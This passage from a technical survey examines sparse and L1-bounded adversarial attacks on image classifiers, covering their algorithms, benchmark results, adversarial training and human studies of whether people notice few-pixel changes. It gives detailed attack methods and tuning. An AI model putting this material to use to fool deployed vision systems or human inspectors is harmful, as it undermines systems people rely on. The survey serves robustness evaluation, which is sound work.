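The medians may still be somewhat low for a robustness test because they include images that the network already misclassified, about 22% to 28% of the total, judging by the accuracies. Networks tend to be less confident about such images, so changing the prediction probably takes fewer pixels, and the new prediction might even be correct. Croce and Hein's median for SparseFool on correctly classified images is in the same range, at 101 pixels.

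The random control rules out the explanation that any few hundred extreme values would confuse these networks. It does not show that SparseFool's choices are close to the best, because the control did not search for effective pixels. A black-box attack that tried many random sets and kept the most damaging would be a much tougher comparison. Even without a search, random changes to a fraction of a percent of the pixels changed the prediction on about one image in ten to one in six.

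### Transfer between networks

An attacker without access to a model's gradients might compute a perturbation on another network and hope that it also fools the target model. Modas and colleagues tested this with three of the ImageNet networks. The last column of the table repeats the random control's results, which Modas and colleagues did not compare with the transfer rates.

| Network attacked | Made on VGG-16 | Made on ResNet-101 | Made on DenseNet-161 | Random control |
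|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | – | 25.3% | 28.2% | 18.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 10.8% | – | 17.5% | 13.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 8.2% | 12.1% | – | 14.5% |

Transfer rates range from 8.2% to 28.2%, and three of the six are lower than the control's fooling rate. The comparison is imperfect because the control changed as many values as SparseFool did on the network under attack. Perturbations made on VGG-16 change a median of 90 pixels, while the control for DenseNet-161 matched a median of 146. The control also pushed every selected value to an extreme. Even so, there is little sign in these figures that positions chosen on another network matter to DenseNet-161.

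According to Modas and colleagues, perturbations transfer better from larger to smaller networks, and the networks must share some information that SparseFool exploits. The pattern could also have simpler causes, since DenseNet-161's perturbations change the most pixels and VGG-16 is the easiest of the three to fool with random changes. Separating these effects would require holding the number of changed pixels fixed and comparing each transferred perturbation with the same changes at random positions.

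Modas adds that dense perturbations transfer better because they exploit directions that more networks share. The low transfer rates make an attack computed on a substitute network a weak test, since a model could withstand it and still be easy to fool using its own gradients.

### Where the changed pixels lie

SparseFool's solver does not use pixel positions, so any spatial pattern in the changes comes from the network's gradients. Modas and colleagues found that in altered ImageNet photographs of animals, the changes were concentrated around important areas such as the head. They did not consistently cluster on any particular feature, such as the eyes or ears, and in many images they also spread to other parts. Perturbations made on three networks for the same photograph surrounded the same areas but were arranged differently within them. This would help explain the low transfer rates,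 because a perturbation can be in the right region for another network and still miss the pixels that network is most sensitive to.

On CIFAR-10, the pixels SparseFool changed often lay on the eyes, ears, nose or mouth. Others seemed to form features of the new class. When the label changed from "bird" to "plane", they looked like wings, a tail or a turbine, and when the new label was "deer", they lay around the head in a shape like antlers.

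These observations come from looking at selected examples. Heads are often near the centre of animal photographs and contain strong edges, so changes could gather there for several reasons. People who know that the label is "deer" can also easily see antlers in a dozen scattered dots. For a firmer test, researchers could mark the head in each photograph, measure the share of changed pixels inside it and compare that with the head's share of the image. They could test the resemblance to the new class by asking people to guess the label from the changed pixels alone.

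### A network trained against dense attacks

A common defence is adversarial training, in which a network learns from images that an attack has altered. Modas describes a test that compares an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with one trained with L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255.

| | Ordinary training | L-infinity training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.74% | 82.17% |
| SparseFool's fooling rate | 100% | 100% |
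| Pixels changed, median | 1.27% (13) | 2.44% (25) |
| Time per image | 0.69 s | 0.30 s |

L-infinity training nearly doubled the median number of pixels SparseFool changed, which matters if an attacker can change only 15 or 20. Modas and colleagues call the increase slight and conclude that this training does not significantly improve robustness to sparse perturbations. The unchanged fooling rate is weak evidence against the defence, because SparseFool had no limit on the number of pixels it could change.

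The doubling also doesn't prove that the network became twice as robust, because both medians are only upper bounds on the number of pixels an attacker must change. On the ordinary ResNet-18, SparseFool changed over six times as many pixels as the one-pixel attack, and this excess may differ on the other network. A tester would need to run a stronger sparse attack on both networks to find out how much protection the training gave.

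Modas attributes the shorter running time to a flatter boundary, which makes SparseFool's linear approximation more accurate. Measurements by Paiton and colleagues support this, showing that adversarial training flattened the boundary and that the training method affected curvature far more than the network's architecture did. A flatter boundary also requires less overshoot, so a value of λ chosen for an ordinary network may change more pixels than necessary on an adversarially trained one and make the defence look better than it is.

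From the same result, Modas infers that sparse and L-infinity perturbations exploit different features of an image. The result is consistent with that idea, but the size of the changes could also explain it. Training with a limit of 8/255 teaches the network to withstand small changes everywhere, whereas SparseFool can change a single value by the full range, about 32 times as much. Such training might not prepare the network for changes that large, even if both attacks exploited the same features.

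## Attacks limited by the L1 norm

SparseFool minimises the L1 norm against a flat estimate of the decision boundary. EAD, FMN, SLIDE and L1-APGD instead take many gradient steps on the network itself while controlling the L1 norm. EAD and FMN are minimum-norm attacks, while SLIDE and L1-APGD keep the perturbation within a fixed L1 budget, ε. All four change individual channel values rather than whole pixels.

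### EAD: shrinking small changes to zero

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, added an L1 penalty to Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. Their attack minimises

c × f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², with x + δ in the box,

where f and c are the same as in the L2 attack and β is the weight on the L1 norm. Statisticians call this mix of L1 and L2 penalties an elastic net, hence the attack's name. With β = 0 it becomes the older attack.

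Plain gradient descent on this sum rarely brings a change to exactly zero. EAD therefore takes a gradient step on the first and last terms only, then applies a shrinking rule to every value:

- If the value is within β of its original, restore the original.
- Otherwise, move the value towards its original by β and clip the result to the valid range.

With β = 0.01, a change of 0.006 becomes 0 and a change of 0.13 becomes 0.12. The rule runs after every step, so a changed value moves back toward its original unless the gradient keeps pushing it away. JSMA and SparseFool have no comparable way to undo a poorly chosen change.

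EAD's β penalises the L1 norm more heavily than its value suggests. The standard version of this method shrinks each change by β times the step size, whereas EAD shrinks it by β itself. At EAD's initial step size of 0.01, the rule therefore acts like an L1 penalty with a weight of 100β, and this factor of 100 grows as the steps get smaller. When Chen and colleagues minimised the same sum with Carlini and Wagner's optimiser, changing β barely affected the L1 norm, and they concluded that this optimiser could not produce L1-based perturbations. The difference in effective weight may explain their result. For the easiest target on MNIST, that optimiser at β = 0.01 and EAD at β = 0.0001 reached nearly the same L1 norm, 12.98 and 12.79.

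EAD tries nine values of c with 1,000 steps each and keeps the successful image whose perturbation has the smallest L1 norm or, in another version, the smallest combined penalty. The table compares the first version, at β = 0.001, with Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack for random targets. Both attacks always succeeded. The last column, the effective support, is (L1/L2)². It equals the number of changed values if they all change by the same amount, and is lower otherwise. Here it is calculated from averages, so it is only a rough guide.

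| Dataset | Attack | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | Effective support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 22.5 | 1.97 | 0.51 | 130 |
| | EAD | 14.1 | 2.21 | 0.77 | 41 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 13.6 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 1,200 |
| | EAD | 6.1 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 98 |
| ImageNet | Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 232 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 108,000 |
| | EAD | 40.9 | 1.60 | 0.29 | 655 |

EAD changes far fewer values but changes each one more. On ImageNet, however, 655 values would occupy at least 219 pixels, more than SparseFool's median on any network it was tested on. EAD did have the harder task of reaching a random target.

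An attack can also use the L1 norm without being sparse. Chen and colleagues tested an older method that divides the gradient by its L1 norm and steps in that direction. This fixes the length of the step but still changes every value with a nonzero gradient. On CIFAR-10, the resulting perturbations had an average L1 norm of 17.5, larger than the L2 attack's.

EAD's perturbations transferred better than the L2 attack's from an ordinary MNIST network to a defensively distilled one. At the best settings for each attack, nearly 99% of EAD's perturbations produced the target class on the distilled network, compared with 88% of the L2 attack's. This result doesn't fit well with Modas's view that dense perturbations transfer better, but the test was an easy one because the two networks shared an architecture.

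### SLIDE: stepping on the largest gradient entries

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, alternates between a step that raises the classifier's loss and a projection, which moves the image to the nearest allowed point. For a given L1 length, the steepest step changes a single value, as in the L1 version of DeepFool. That is too slow for an attack with only 100 steps. SLIDE, which Tramèr and Boneh introduced in 2019, instead spreads each step equally over the k values with the largest gradients:

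change to value i = η × sign(g_i) / k if |g_i| is among the k largest, and 0 otherwise,

where g is the gradient of the loss and η is the L1 length of the step. On CIFAR-10, k is normally 1% of the values, or 31. In the tests that Croce and Hein ran for *Mind the box*, η was 3.06 for a budget of 12, so each chosen value moved by about 0.1.

The best k for SLIDE varies between models. Of the five settings that Croce and Hein tried, the default of 1% gave the lowest robust accuracy on eight of twelve CIFAR-10 models. A poor choice can make a model look much more robust than it is. On one model trained against L-infinity attacks, robust accuracy under SLIDE was 14.2% with k at 1%, 34.0% at 0.1% and 59.4% at 10%.

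### Why clipping after the projection wastes budget

The original version of SLIDE first projects the perturbation onto the L1 ball, the set of perturbations whose L1 norm is at most ε, and then clips the image to the valid range. The projection subtracts the same amount, λ, from the size of every change and sets any change smaller than λ to zero. The attack chooses λ so that the sizes of the remaining changes add up to ε. If some of these changes push pixel values outside the valid range, clipping removes the excess and leaves the perturbation with an L1 norm below ε.

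In the earlier example, the gradient is (4, 3), the gap is 1.2 and the starting values are 0.9 and 0.2. Suppose the budget is 0.4 and the latest step would raise the first value by 0.6 and the second by 0.4.

| | First value | Second value | L1 norm | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed change | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | – |
| After projection onto the ball | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | – |
| After clipping | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
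| Exact projection | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

The projection subtracts 0.3 from both changes to meet the budget. The first value can rise by only 0.1, so clipping removes another 0.2 from its change and leaves half the budget unused. The resulting changes close only 0.7 of the gap, so the attack fails.

An exact projection finds the nearest point that meets both limits. If v_i is the proposed change to value i and r_i is the room that value has in the direction of the change, the new size of the change is

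min(|v_i| − λ, r_i), or 0 if that is negative,

where λ is the smallest number from 0 upwards that brings the total within ε. The first change counts as only 0.1 from the outset, so λ falls from 0.3 to 0.1 and the second value keeps a change of 0.3. The result closes 1.3 of the gap, so the attack succeeds with the same budget. Croce and Hein show how to find λ by sorting, which takes about as long as projecting onto the ball alone.

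Later steps can recover some of the lost budget, but a sparse step may lose it again. If the next step after clipping adds 0.5 to the first value only, the proposal is (0.6, 0.1). Projecting and clipping turn this into (0.1, 0), which uses less of the budget than before. Croce and Hein prove that the two-stage method never gives a larger L1 norm than the exact projection. In their simulations with random images and gradients, the two-stage method left much of the budget unused when steps changed fewer than about 50 values, and SLIDE changes 31 per step.

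### L1-APGD: adapting the step to the image

L1-APGD combines the exact projection with a step like SLIDE's, but it adjusts the number of values it changes, k, and the step length during the run. Croce and Hein justify varying k by deriving the steepest step under both the L1 budget and the valid pixel range. That step works like SparseFool's solver, except that it stops when it has used up the budget. With a budget of 12 on a random image of CIFAR-10's size, the step changes about 25 values on average, because a value can typically move by about 0.5 before it leaves the valid range. The number varies with the image and the gradient.

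The attack starts with k at a fifth of all values, 614 on CIFAR-10, to make fast early progress. After every 4% of its steps, it resets k to the number of values changed in the best image so far, divided by 1.5. The step length starts at ε. If k has fallen by less than 5% since the last check, the attack divides the step length by 1.5, down to a minimum of ε/10. Otherwise, it resets the step length to ε and restarts from the best image. The stronger version uses a budget of 3ε for the first 30% of its steps and 2ε for the next 30%, which helps it find a good starting point for the real budget.

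The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 12. The single attacks ran for 100 steps, except EAD, which ran for 900. L1-AutoAttack combines L1-APGD (run with two losses), the L1 version of FAB, and Square Attack, a black-box random search.

| Model | EAD | SLIDE | L1-APGD | L1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against L-infinity attacks | 14.5% | 14.2% | 8.0% | 4.9% |
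| Trained against L2 attacks | 37.7% | 32.3% | 27.1% | 24.0% |
| Trained against L1-APGD | 64.6% | 66.6% | 61.3% | 60.3% |
| Defence that makes gradients uninformative | 44.9% | 33.3% | 41.4% | 16.9% |

L1-APGD was the strongest white-box attack on 11 of the 12 models in the comparison. The exception is the model in the last row, where Square Attack, which does not use gradients, alone reached 20.2%. A test using only gradient-based attacks would have greatly overestimated this model's robustness. The exact projection explains only part of L1-APGD's lead over SLIDE, since giving SLIDE the same projection improved it only slightly.

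Some published claims of L1 robustness were far too high. L1-AutoAttack reduced the robust accuracy of a model from Xu and Yang from the reported 59.6% to 7.6%. Training against a weak attack can also make a network appear more robust than it is. When Croce and Hein trained a network with ten-step SLIDE at the default k, it stayed robust to SLIDE, but its robust accuracy under L1-APGD fell to nearly zero partway through training. They suspect that SLIDE's perturbations all had similar sparsity, so the network never learned to resist perturbations with different sparsity. Training with ten-step L1-APGD avoided the problem.

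### FMN: a budget that adapts

FMN, which Pintor and colleagues introduced in 2021, also alternates gradient steps with projections, but it changes the radius of the ball between steps. It shrinks the radius when the current image fools the network, so that the next perturbation has to be smaller, and enlarges it when the image fails. The attack thus moves back and forth across the decision boundary and keeps the smallest perturbation that fooled the network.

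*How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) compared FMN with L1-APGD on six ordinary networks, running each attack for 100 steps. Neither attack was consistently better. The difference in success rate ranged from 5 percentage points in L1-APGD's favor on a CIFAR-100 network to 12.5 points in FMN's favor on an ImageNet vision transformer.

### Whether L1 attacks are sparse

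Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, measured how sparse perturbations are when the exponent p of the attack's norm varies from 1 to 2, using nine architectures and four datasets of colour images. They used L1-APGD for p = 1 and a Frank-Wolfe attack for higher values. A Frank-Wolfe attack finds the allowed point that would raise the loss most if the loss were linear, then moves part of the way there, so it needs no projection. It requires p above 1, and the lowest value they used with it was 1.01.

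For each model, dataset and norm, Duhme and colleagues set the budget so that accuracy fell to a third of its normal level. On most models, L1-APGD was less sparse by L0 count than the Frank-Wolfe attack at p = 1.01. The difference must come largely from the algorithms, since the two norms are almost the same.

The Frank-Wolfe result is less surprising because, before the box constraint applies, the attack's step has the same form as DeepFool's step for a general Lp norm. At p = 1.01, each value's change is proportional to the 100th power of its gradient, so a value whose gradient is 10% below the largest gets about 0.003% of the largest change. In exact arithmetic, every value with a nonzero gradient would still change, so rounding helps determine the L0 count. A tester should state whether the count comes from the floating-point values or from the image after rounding to 255 steps.

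Adversarial training on perturbations with p drawn at random between 1 and 2 made both attacks less sparse. Attacks on the vision transformers already had to change a large share of the pixels, and after this training they changed almost the whole image. Duhme and colleagues take this as a sign that the training protects particularly well against sparse attacks. But a more robust model needs a larger budget to bring its accuracy down to a third, and a larger budget usually changes more values. A test at a fixed number of changed pixels would measure the protection more directly.

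They also used two softer measures of sparsity, the Gini index and the Hoyer measure, which give little weight to tiny changes. Both peaked near p = 1.3 instead of p = 1. The paper describes L1-APGD as less sparse than the p = 1.01 attack on these measures in one passage and more sparse in another, so the comparison is unclear.

### Capping each value's change

If L1 attacks succeed because they can make a few large changes, limiting the size of each change should stop them. Shirian and colleagues tested this by adding a cap c to the L1 budget, so that no value could change by more than c. After every step, they projected the perturbation onto the set of perturbations that satisfy the budget, the cap and the box constraint. They tried six caps, from 64/255 to 2/255, with L1-APGD, SLIDE and FMN on six ordinary networks. The L1 budget was 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 on ImageNet.

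For each of the 18 combinations, they selected the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the attack's original success rate. The median selected cap was 8/255, and none exceeded 32/255. At these caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their original success rate, the median peak change fell by 80%, and effective support nearly tripled. The tightness of the caps is more informative than the 97%, which partly reflects the 95% minimum used to select them.

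The table below shows the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The last two columns give the drop in median LPIPS and DISTS, which are learned measures of how different two images look.

| Attack | Selected cap | Success, uncapped | Success, capped | Fall in peak change | Effective support | LPIPS | DISTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1-APGD | 4/255 | 89.0% | 85.0% | 97% | × 8.4 | −68% | −62% |
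| SLIDE | 8/255 | 86.3% | 83.4% | 80% | × 2.0 | −26% | −18% |
| FMN | 8/255 | 89.7% | 88.8% | 84% | × 3.4 | −38% | −33% |

L1-APGD's success rate fell by only four points when no value could change by more than 4/255. Using the full L1 budget of 20 under that cap requires changing at least 1,275 values, so the attack had replaced a few large changes with many small ones.

A capped attack might look less concentrated because it uses less of its budget. To check this, Shirian and colleagues reran the uncapped attack on each image with a budget equal to the L1 norm of the capped perturbation. The uncapped attack still concentrated its changes more. For L1-APGD on ResNet-50, the median peak change was 0.457 without the cap and 0.016 with it, and the median effective support was 215 without the cap and 1,770 with it.

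The lower LPIPS and DISTS values are not proof that people would find the changes harder to see. A cap is also not the only way to lower these values. FMN without a cap had a median LPIPS of 0.0041, below the 0.0049 for L1-APGD with a cap. FMN is designed to minimise the L1 norm, while L1-APGD's objective does not favour using less than the full budget, so the values probably depend on the total change as well as its distribution.

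The cap has to apply during the attack. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a cap of 16/255, L1-APGD succeeded on about 92% of images when it applied the cap during the attack, but on only 47% when the testers clipped its finished perturbations. Clipping afterwards cut FMN's success rate to 3.8%, 88 points lower than when it applied the cap during the attack. FMN's success rate probably fell further because FMN looks for images just past the decision boundary, where losing even a small part of the perturbation can undo the attack. L1-APGD keeps raising the loss after it has succeeded, which leaves some margin.

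Some capped attacks did better than uncapped ones. On the ImageNet vision transformer, L1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped attack must have failed to find some perturbations that would have worked. The selected cap for this model, 4/255, gave 67.3%, more than the uncapped result but only 85% of the best one. The uncapped success rate was therefore too weak a baseline here. On ResNet-50, running L1-APGD five times instead of once reduced the advantage of a loose cap from 4 percentage points to 2.

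Models trained to resist attacks gave mixed results. On a model trained against L1 attacks, L1-APGD kept 97% of its success with a cap of 32/255, but it had fooled only 8.7% of images without the cap. On two models trained against L-infinity attacks, L1-APGD lost more than 5% of its success under every cap. This fits the earlier suggestion that such training protects mainly against small changes. SLIDE's result on the ImageNet model fits less well, because it kept all its success with a cap of 4/255. However, SLIDE fooled only 6% of the images there, or about 44, compared with 21% for L1-APGD, so this result may mostly reflect SLIDE's weakness on that model.

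### From an L1 budget to a number of pixels

A colour pixel can contribute at most 3 to the L1 norm, so an L1 budget of 12 covers every possible change to four pixels. If no perturbation within that budget can fool the network on an image, no four-pixel attack can either. A change to five pixels may exceed this budget. Covering every change to 20 pixels requires a budget of 60, both on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, where Croce and Hein used that budget.

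Even within those limits, a failed L1 attack is only weak evidence that no few-pixel solution exists, because the attack may have missed one that its budget allowed. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, uncapped L1-APGD had a median effective support of 37 values, which means at least 13 pixels. The one-pixel attack needed a median of two pixels on another ResNet-18. L1-APGD maximises the loss within its budget, and this objective does not favour changing fewer pixels.

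A successful L1 attack does not imply that a few-pixel attack would also succeed. On ordinary networks, the capped attacks succeeded nearly as often using only small changes, and many of their perturbations may have no few-pixel equivalent with the same L1 norm. L1 results probably indicate few-pixel weaknesses better on the L-infinity-trained models, where L1-APGD depended more on large changes.

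The individual perturbations are more useful than the overall L1 score. For each successful adversarial image, a tester can restore any changed pixels that the attack did not need, then count the rest. These counts give an upper bound on robust accuracy at every pixel budget k, though often a loose one.

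## How few-pixel changes look to people

An adversarial change can be visible, as long as people still give the picture its original label. People may not notice the change. If they do, they may blame dust, a faulty sensor or deliberate tampering, and still name the object correctly. For example, a stop sign covered in white dots is obviously damaged but still recognizable as a stop sign. The studies described below measured whether participants noticed a change or how they labeled the image. None asked whether an image looked tampered with, which matters most if the attacker has to get past a human inspector.

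### Scattered dots and faint noise

Attacks under an L0 limit tend to produce isolated, high-contrast dots because the limit doesn't cap the size of each change. An L-infinity limit allows any number of changes, so attacks under it spread faint noise over the whole image. L2 attacks fall between the two, with uneven noise because they change values with steep gradients more than the rest. On ImageNet, the largest changes made by EAD, a sparser attack, were roughly ten times as large as those made by Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack.

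A linear score shows why an attacker can't make changes that are both few and small. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has a margin of 12, and every value can lower the margin by 0.5 per unit of change. The changes must then add up to 24, however the attacker divides them.

| Values sharing the change | Change to each | In steps out of 255 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 255 | 24 | 4.90 |
| 240 | 0.1 | 25.5 | 24 | 1.55 |
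| 3,072 (all) | 0.0078 | 2 | 24 | 0.43 |

If n values with slope s change equally to cover a margin of m, each must move by m / (n × s), so halving the number of values doubles the change to each. The L1 norm is the same for any n, so when slopes are equal, minimizing it does not favor dots over noise. Real gradients are uneven, which helps the sparse attack. Changing 12 values with a slope of 1 would be enough, if the attacker could find them, but each would still have to move by the full range.

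L-infinity noise is faint only when its limit is small. *Multi-concept adversarial attacks* (2021) describes L-infinity changes to digits as more aggressive to the human eye than L1 changes, and L2 noise as more evenly spread than either. These descriptions are the researchers' impressions, not test results, but they suggest that dense changes are not always less visible than sparse ones.

### Contrast, texture and size

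The eye responds mainly to differences between neighbouring areas, and much less to absolute brightness. A white dot therefore stands out against a clear sky or the black background of an MNIST digit. The same dot is hard to find in gravel or foliage because existing texture raises the contrast a new detail needs to be visible, an effect vision scientists call masking. The eye also adds up light over a small area, so below a certain size, a smaller spot needs more contrast to be visible. A single changed pixel can therefore go unseen at a contrast that would be obvious in a patch of a hundred pixels.

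How large a pixel appears depends on the screen and the viewing distance. On a desktop monitor with 96 pixels per inch, viewed from 60 centimetres, one pixel spans about 1.5 minutes of arc. On a phone with 400 pixels per inch, viewed from 30 centimetres, it spans about 0.7 minutes of arc. People with normal sight can separate details of roughly one minute of arc, although they can see a point of any size if it is bright enough, such as a star.

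Many pictures of sparse attacks are enlargements, because an MNIST digit at its original size would be about 7 millimetres wide on that monitor. Enlarging an image four times in each direction by copying pixels turns each changed pixel into a block of 16 screen pixels, while smooth interpolation blurs it into its surroundings. Reports on whether a sparse change is visible should therefore state the display size and the method of enlargement.

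### When people first notice a change

Researchers often assume that nobody will notice a change with a small norm. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers on attacks and found that 27 measured changes with a norm of the pixel values. About half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception.

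To test that assumption, they showed people three photographs of 299 × 299 pixels (a panda, a macaw and a cat). Participants pressed a key to strengthen a change one step at a time, and submitted the image when the difference from the original became just noticeable. They could go back to the original at any point. If they saw nothing after 128 steps, about half the full range, they could give up. Each photograph came with ten patterns of change:

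- One value in the red channel, at the centre or at a random place.
- 288 values, as scattered dots, as a small block or around the animal's eyes.
- A square of 101 × 101 pixels in the centre.
- The whole image.
- Noise from two dense attacks, FGSM and PGD.

Four extra trials, in which the picture suddenly became very noisy, caught people who were clicking through without looking. Of the 68 participants, 42 passed all four.

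Many of the viewers never noticed the single red value. The table gives the median results for four of the patterns on the panda. The norms, calculated here from those medians, use the 0 to 1 scale. The 3-norm is the cube root of the sum of the cubed absolute changes.

| Change | Values changed | Just noticeable at (steps out of 255) | L1 | L2 | 3-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red channel of 288 scattered pixels | 288 | 57.5 | 65 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
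| All channels of 96 scattered pixels | 288 | 31 | 35 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Central square | 30,603 | 6 | 720 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| Whole image | 268,203 | 9.5 | 9,992 | 19.3 | 2.4 |
| Largest divided by smallest | 931 | 9.6 | 285 | 9.4 | 3.3 |

None of these norms matches how people judge the changes, since one that did would have about the same value in every row. L1 varies by a factor of 285 across the rows, and the L-infinity norm, which here equals the number of steps, varies by a factor of nearly ten.

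The first two rows also rule out every other norm of this family as a measure of visibility. Both patterns change 288 values by equal amounts, so under any such norm people should notice them at the same step, yet they needed almost twice the change when it affected only the red channel. This may be partly because a red-only change alters brightness less. Position also mattered in the cat photograph, where participants noticed changes to 288 red values around the eyes at 37 steps, but changes to the same number of values scattered over the photograph only at 62.

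SparseFool's changes to animal photographs clustered around the head, where people probably look first. An attack that changes whole pixels may produce more visible dots than one that changes single channels, even when both change the same number of channels.

The last two rows of the table are an exception to the rule that changes to larger areas are easier to notice. The central square became visible on the panda before the whole-image pattern did, although the square changed only about a ninth as many values. Sen and colleagues suspect that the square's border stood out against the black-and-white fur. FGSM noise, which has fine local contrast everywhere, became noticeable on the same photograph at an average change of about 4 steps per value, less than half the 9.5 steps for the whole-image pattern.

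Of the measures tested, the 3-norm varied least across patterns and participants. It also fits a remark in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) that how large a change looks to a person depends on both the number of changed pixels and the largest change. But all the measures were poor, and three photographs are limited evidence for choosing the 3-norm.

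The 3-norm, a rough guide to visibility, suggests that concentrating a change makes it easier to see. If n values each change by a, the 3-norm is a × n^(1/3), so halving n would allow a to grow by only 26% at equal visibility, but a must double to change the linear score by the same amount. In the example with a margin of 12, the 3-norm is 2.9 for 24 values, 0.62 for 240 and 0.11 for all 3,072. The just-noticeable values on the panda ran from 0.7 to 2.4, which would make the 24 dots visible and the dense noise invisible. Those values come from a large photograph and the example uses a small image, so only the direction of the effect is reliable.

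Distances between a network's internal features were worse than the pixel norms at giving equal values for equally noticeable changes. On the macaw, just-noticeable PGD noise moved the features of Inception-v3 a median distance of 13.6, while just-noticeable red dots moved them 1.8. Attacks are designed to disturb networks, so a network-based measure is likely to give their noise a large value. The same concern applies to learned measures such as LPIPS, although its designers fitted it to human judgements. SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and the earth mover's distance, which compares the images' distributions of pixel values, also gave unequal values for equally noticeable changes.

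An attack can instead use human judgment directly. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) runs an evolutionary search guided by human perception to alter traffic signs and CIFAR-10 images, and compares the results with those of a search based on the L1 norm. This avoids choosing a formula, but it requires human input for every image, which is impractical for testing thousands of images.

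Sen and colleagues' results suggest that people would notice many sparse attacks on photographs, at least when they can compare them with the original. The 96 scattered dots covered 0.11% of the panda photograph, slightly less than the 0.14% to 0.29% that SparseFool changed on ImageNet, and became noticeable when their values changed by an eighth of the full range. SparseFool often changes single channels, which is harder to see, but it can change them by much more than the 57.5 steps at which red dots became noticeable. People would be more likely to miss an attack on one or two pixels of a large photograph, since many participants missed a single changed value. But that value changed in one channel by at most half the range, so a pixel that turned from black to white would be easier to spot.

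A person inspecting an image usually has no original to compare it with, which should make faint noise much harder to detect because it can pass for ordinary sensor noise or compression artifacts. Bright isolated dots are probably less affected, since a viewer can tell that a green pixel doesn't belong in a grey wall without seeing the original.

### Whether people still name the digit correctly

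In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot and colleagues showed MNIST digits to 349 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one. The first of the study's three parts used unaltered digits as a baseline, the second varied the share of pixels that JSMA changed, and the third varied how much it changed each pixel's brightness.

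| Images | Participants | Recognised as a digit | Named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 74 | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Up to 14.29% of pixels changed, full step | 184 in this part | 95% | 90% |
| More than 14.29% changed, full step | the same part | not given | 71% |
| Smaller steps | 203 in this part | 96% | 95% |
| Full step, brightening | the same part | little changed | 90% |
| Full step, darkening | the same part | little changed | 90.5% |

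The three groups add up to 461, so some of the 349 people must have taken part more than once.

When JSMA changed no more than 112 pixels, its limit in the main experiment, people named the digit correctly about 90% of the time, compared with a baseline of 95.3%. Their error rate roughly doubled, from 4.7% to 10%. The 90% figure covers images with slight changes as well as those with the full 112 pixels changed. An average successful attack changed only 32 pixels, so people probably do better than 90% on typical examples.

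With steps of 0.7 or less per pixel, brighter or darker, people named the digits about as accurately as unaltered ones, though smaller steps also mean changing more pixels. Papernot and colleagues also thought that darkened pixels looked harder to detect than brightened ones. In the study, people named digits about equally well with darkened pixels (90.5%) and brightened ones (90%), but someone can name a digit correctly and still notice that it has been altered.

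The study supports only the conclusion that most people can still read a digit despite the dots. The paper states that people cannot perceive the changes, citing the fact that participants still named the digits correctly. But participants answered no questions about the dots, and dozens of white pixels are plainly visible on a black background in the paper's own pictures.

### Small budgets that change the right answer

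If a limited number of changes could turn a 3 into something everyone reads as an 8, a classifier that answered "8" would be correct. An attack budget that allows such changes does not measure a weakness of the classifier. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) tested whether common budgets allow such changes.

The study had 399 participants in the United States. Each saw only one of three kinds of image: unaltered, altered to fool only a network, or altered to fool people as well. This meant nobody could recognise an altered image from having seen its original. Every participant labelled 25 images, each shown at its original size and enlarged two and four times.

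For L0, the team used 75 MNIST digits and a network trained to resist L-infinity attacks. JSMA, limited to changing 15% of the pixels, succeeded on 68 digits and changed an average of 4.90% of the pixels, or about 38. For the third group, a team member edited the digits by hand in a drawing program, checking the network's prediction while trying to change as few pixels as possible. These edits changed an average of 4.48% of the pixels, or about 35.

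The table gives the share of answers that matched the original label.

| Norm and dataset | Size of the change | Unaltered | Altered to fool only the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | about 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

People read the JSMA digits as well as the unaltered ones. Almost nobody gave the hand-edited digits their original label, although the edits changed slightly fewer pixels than JSMA did. Participants were confident in these answers, at 4.19 on a scale of 1 to 5. The position of the changed pixels therefore matters far more than their number. Thirty-five pixels in the right places can close a loop or erase a stroke, while JSMA's dots mostly leave the strokes readable.

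In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) searched unaltered MNIST images for the closest pairs of digits from different classes, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. The closest pair by L0 differed in only 63 pixels, so JSMA's limit of 112 would be enough to turn one genuine digit into another. Goodfellow also shows that a digit of another class can be closer than a noisy copy of the same digit under each of L0, L1 and L2. Uniform noise is the worst case for L0 because it changes every pixel but leaves the digit easy to read.

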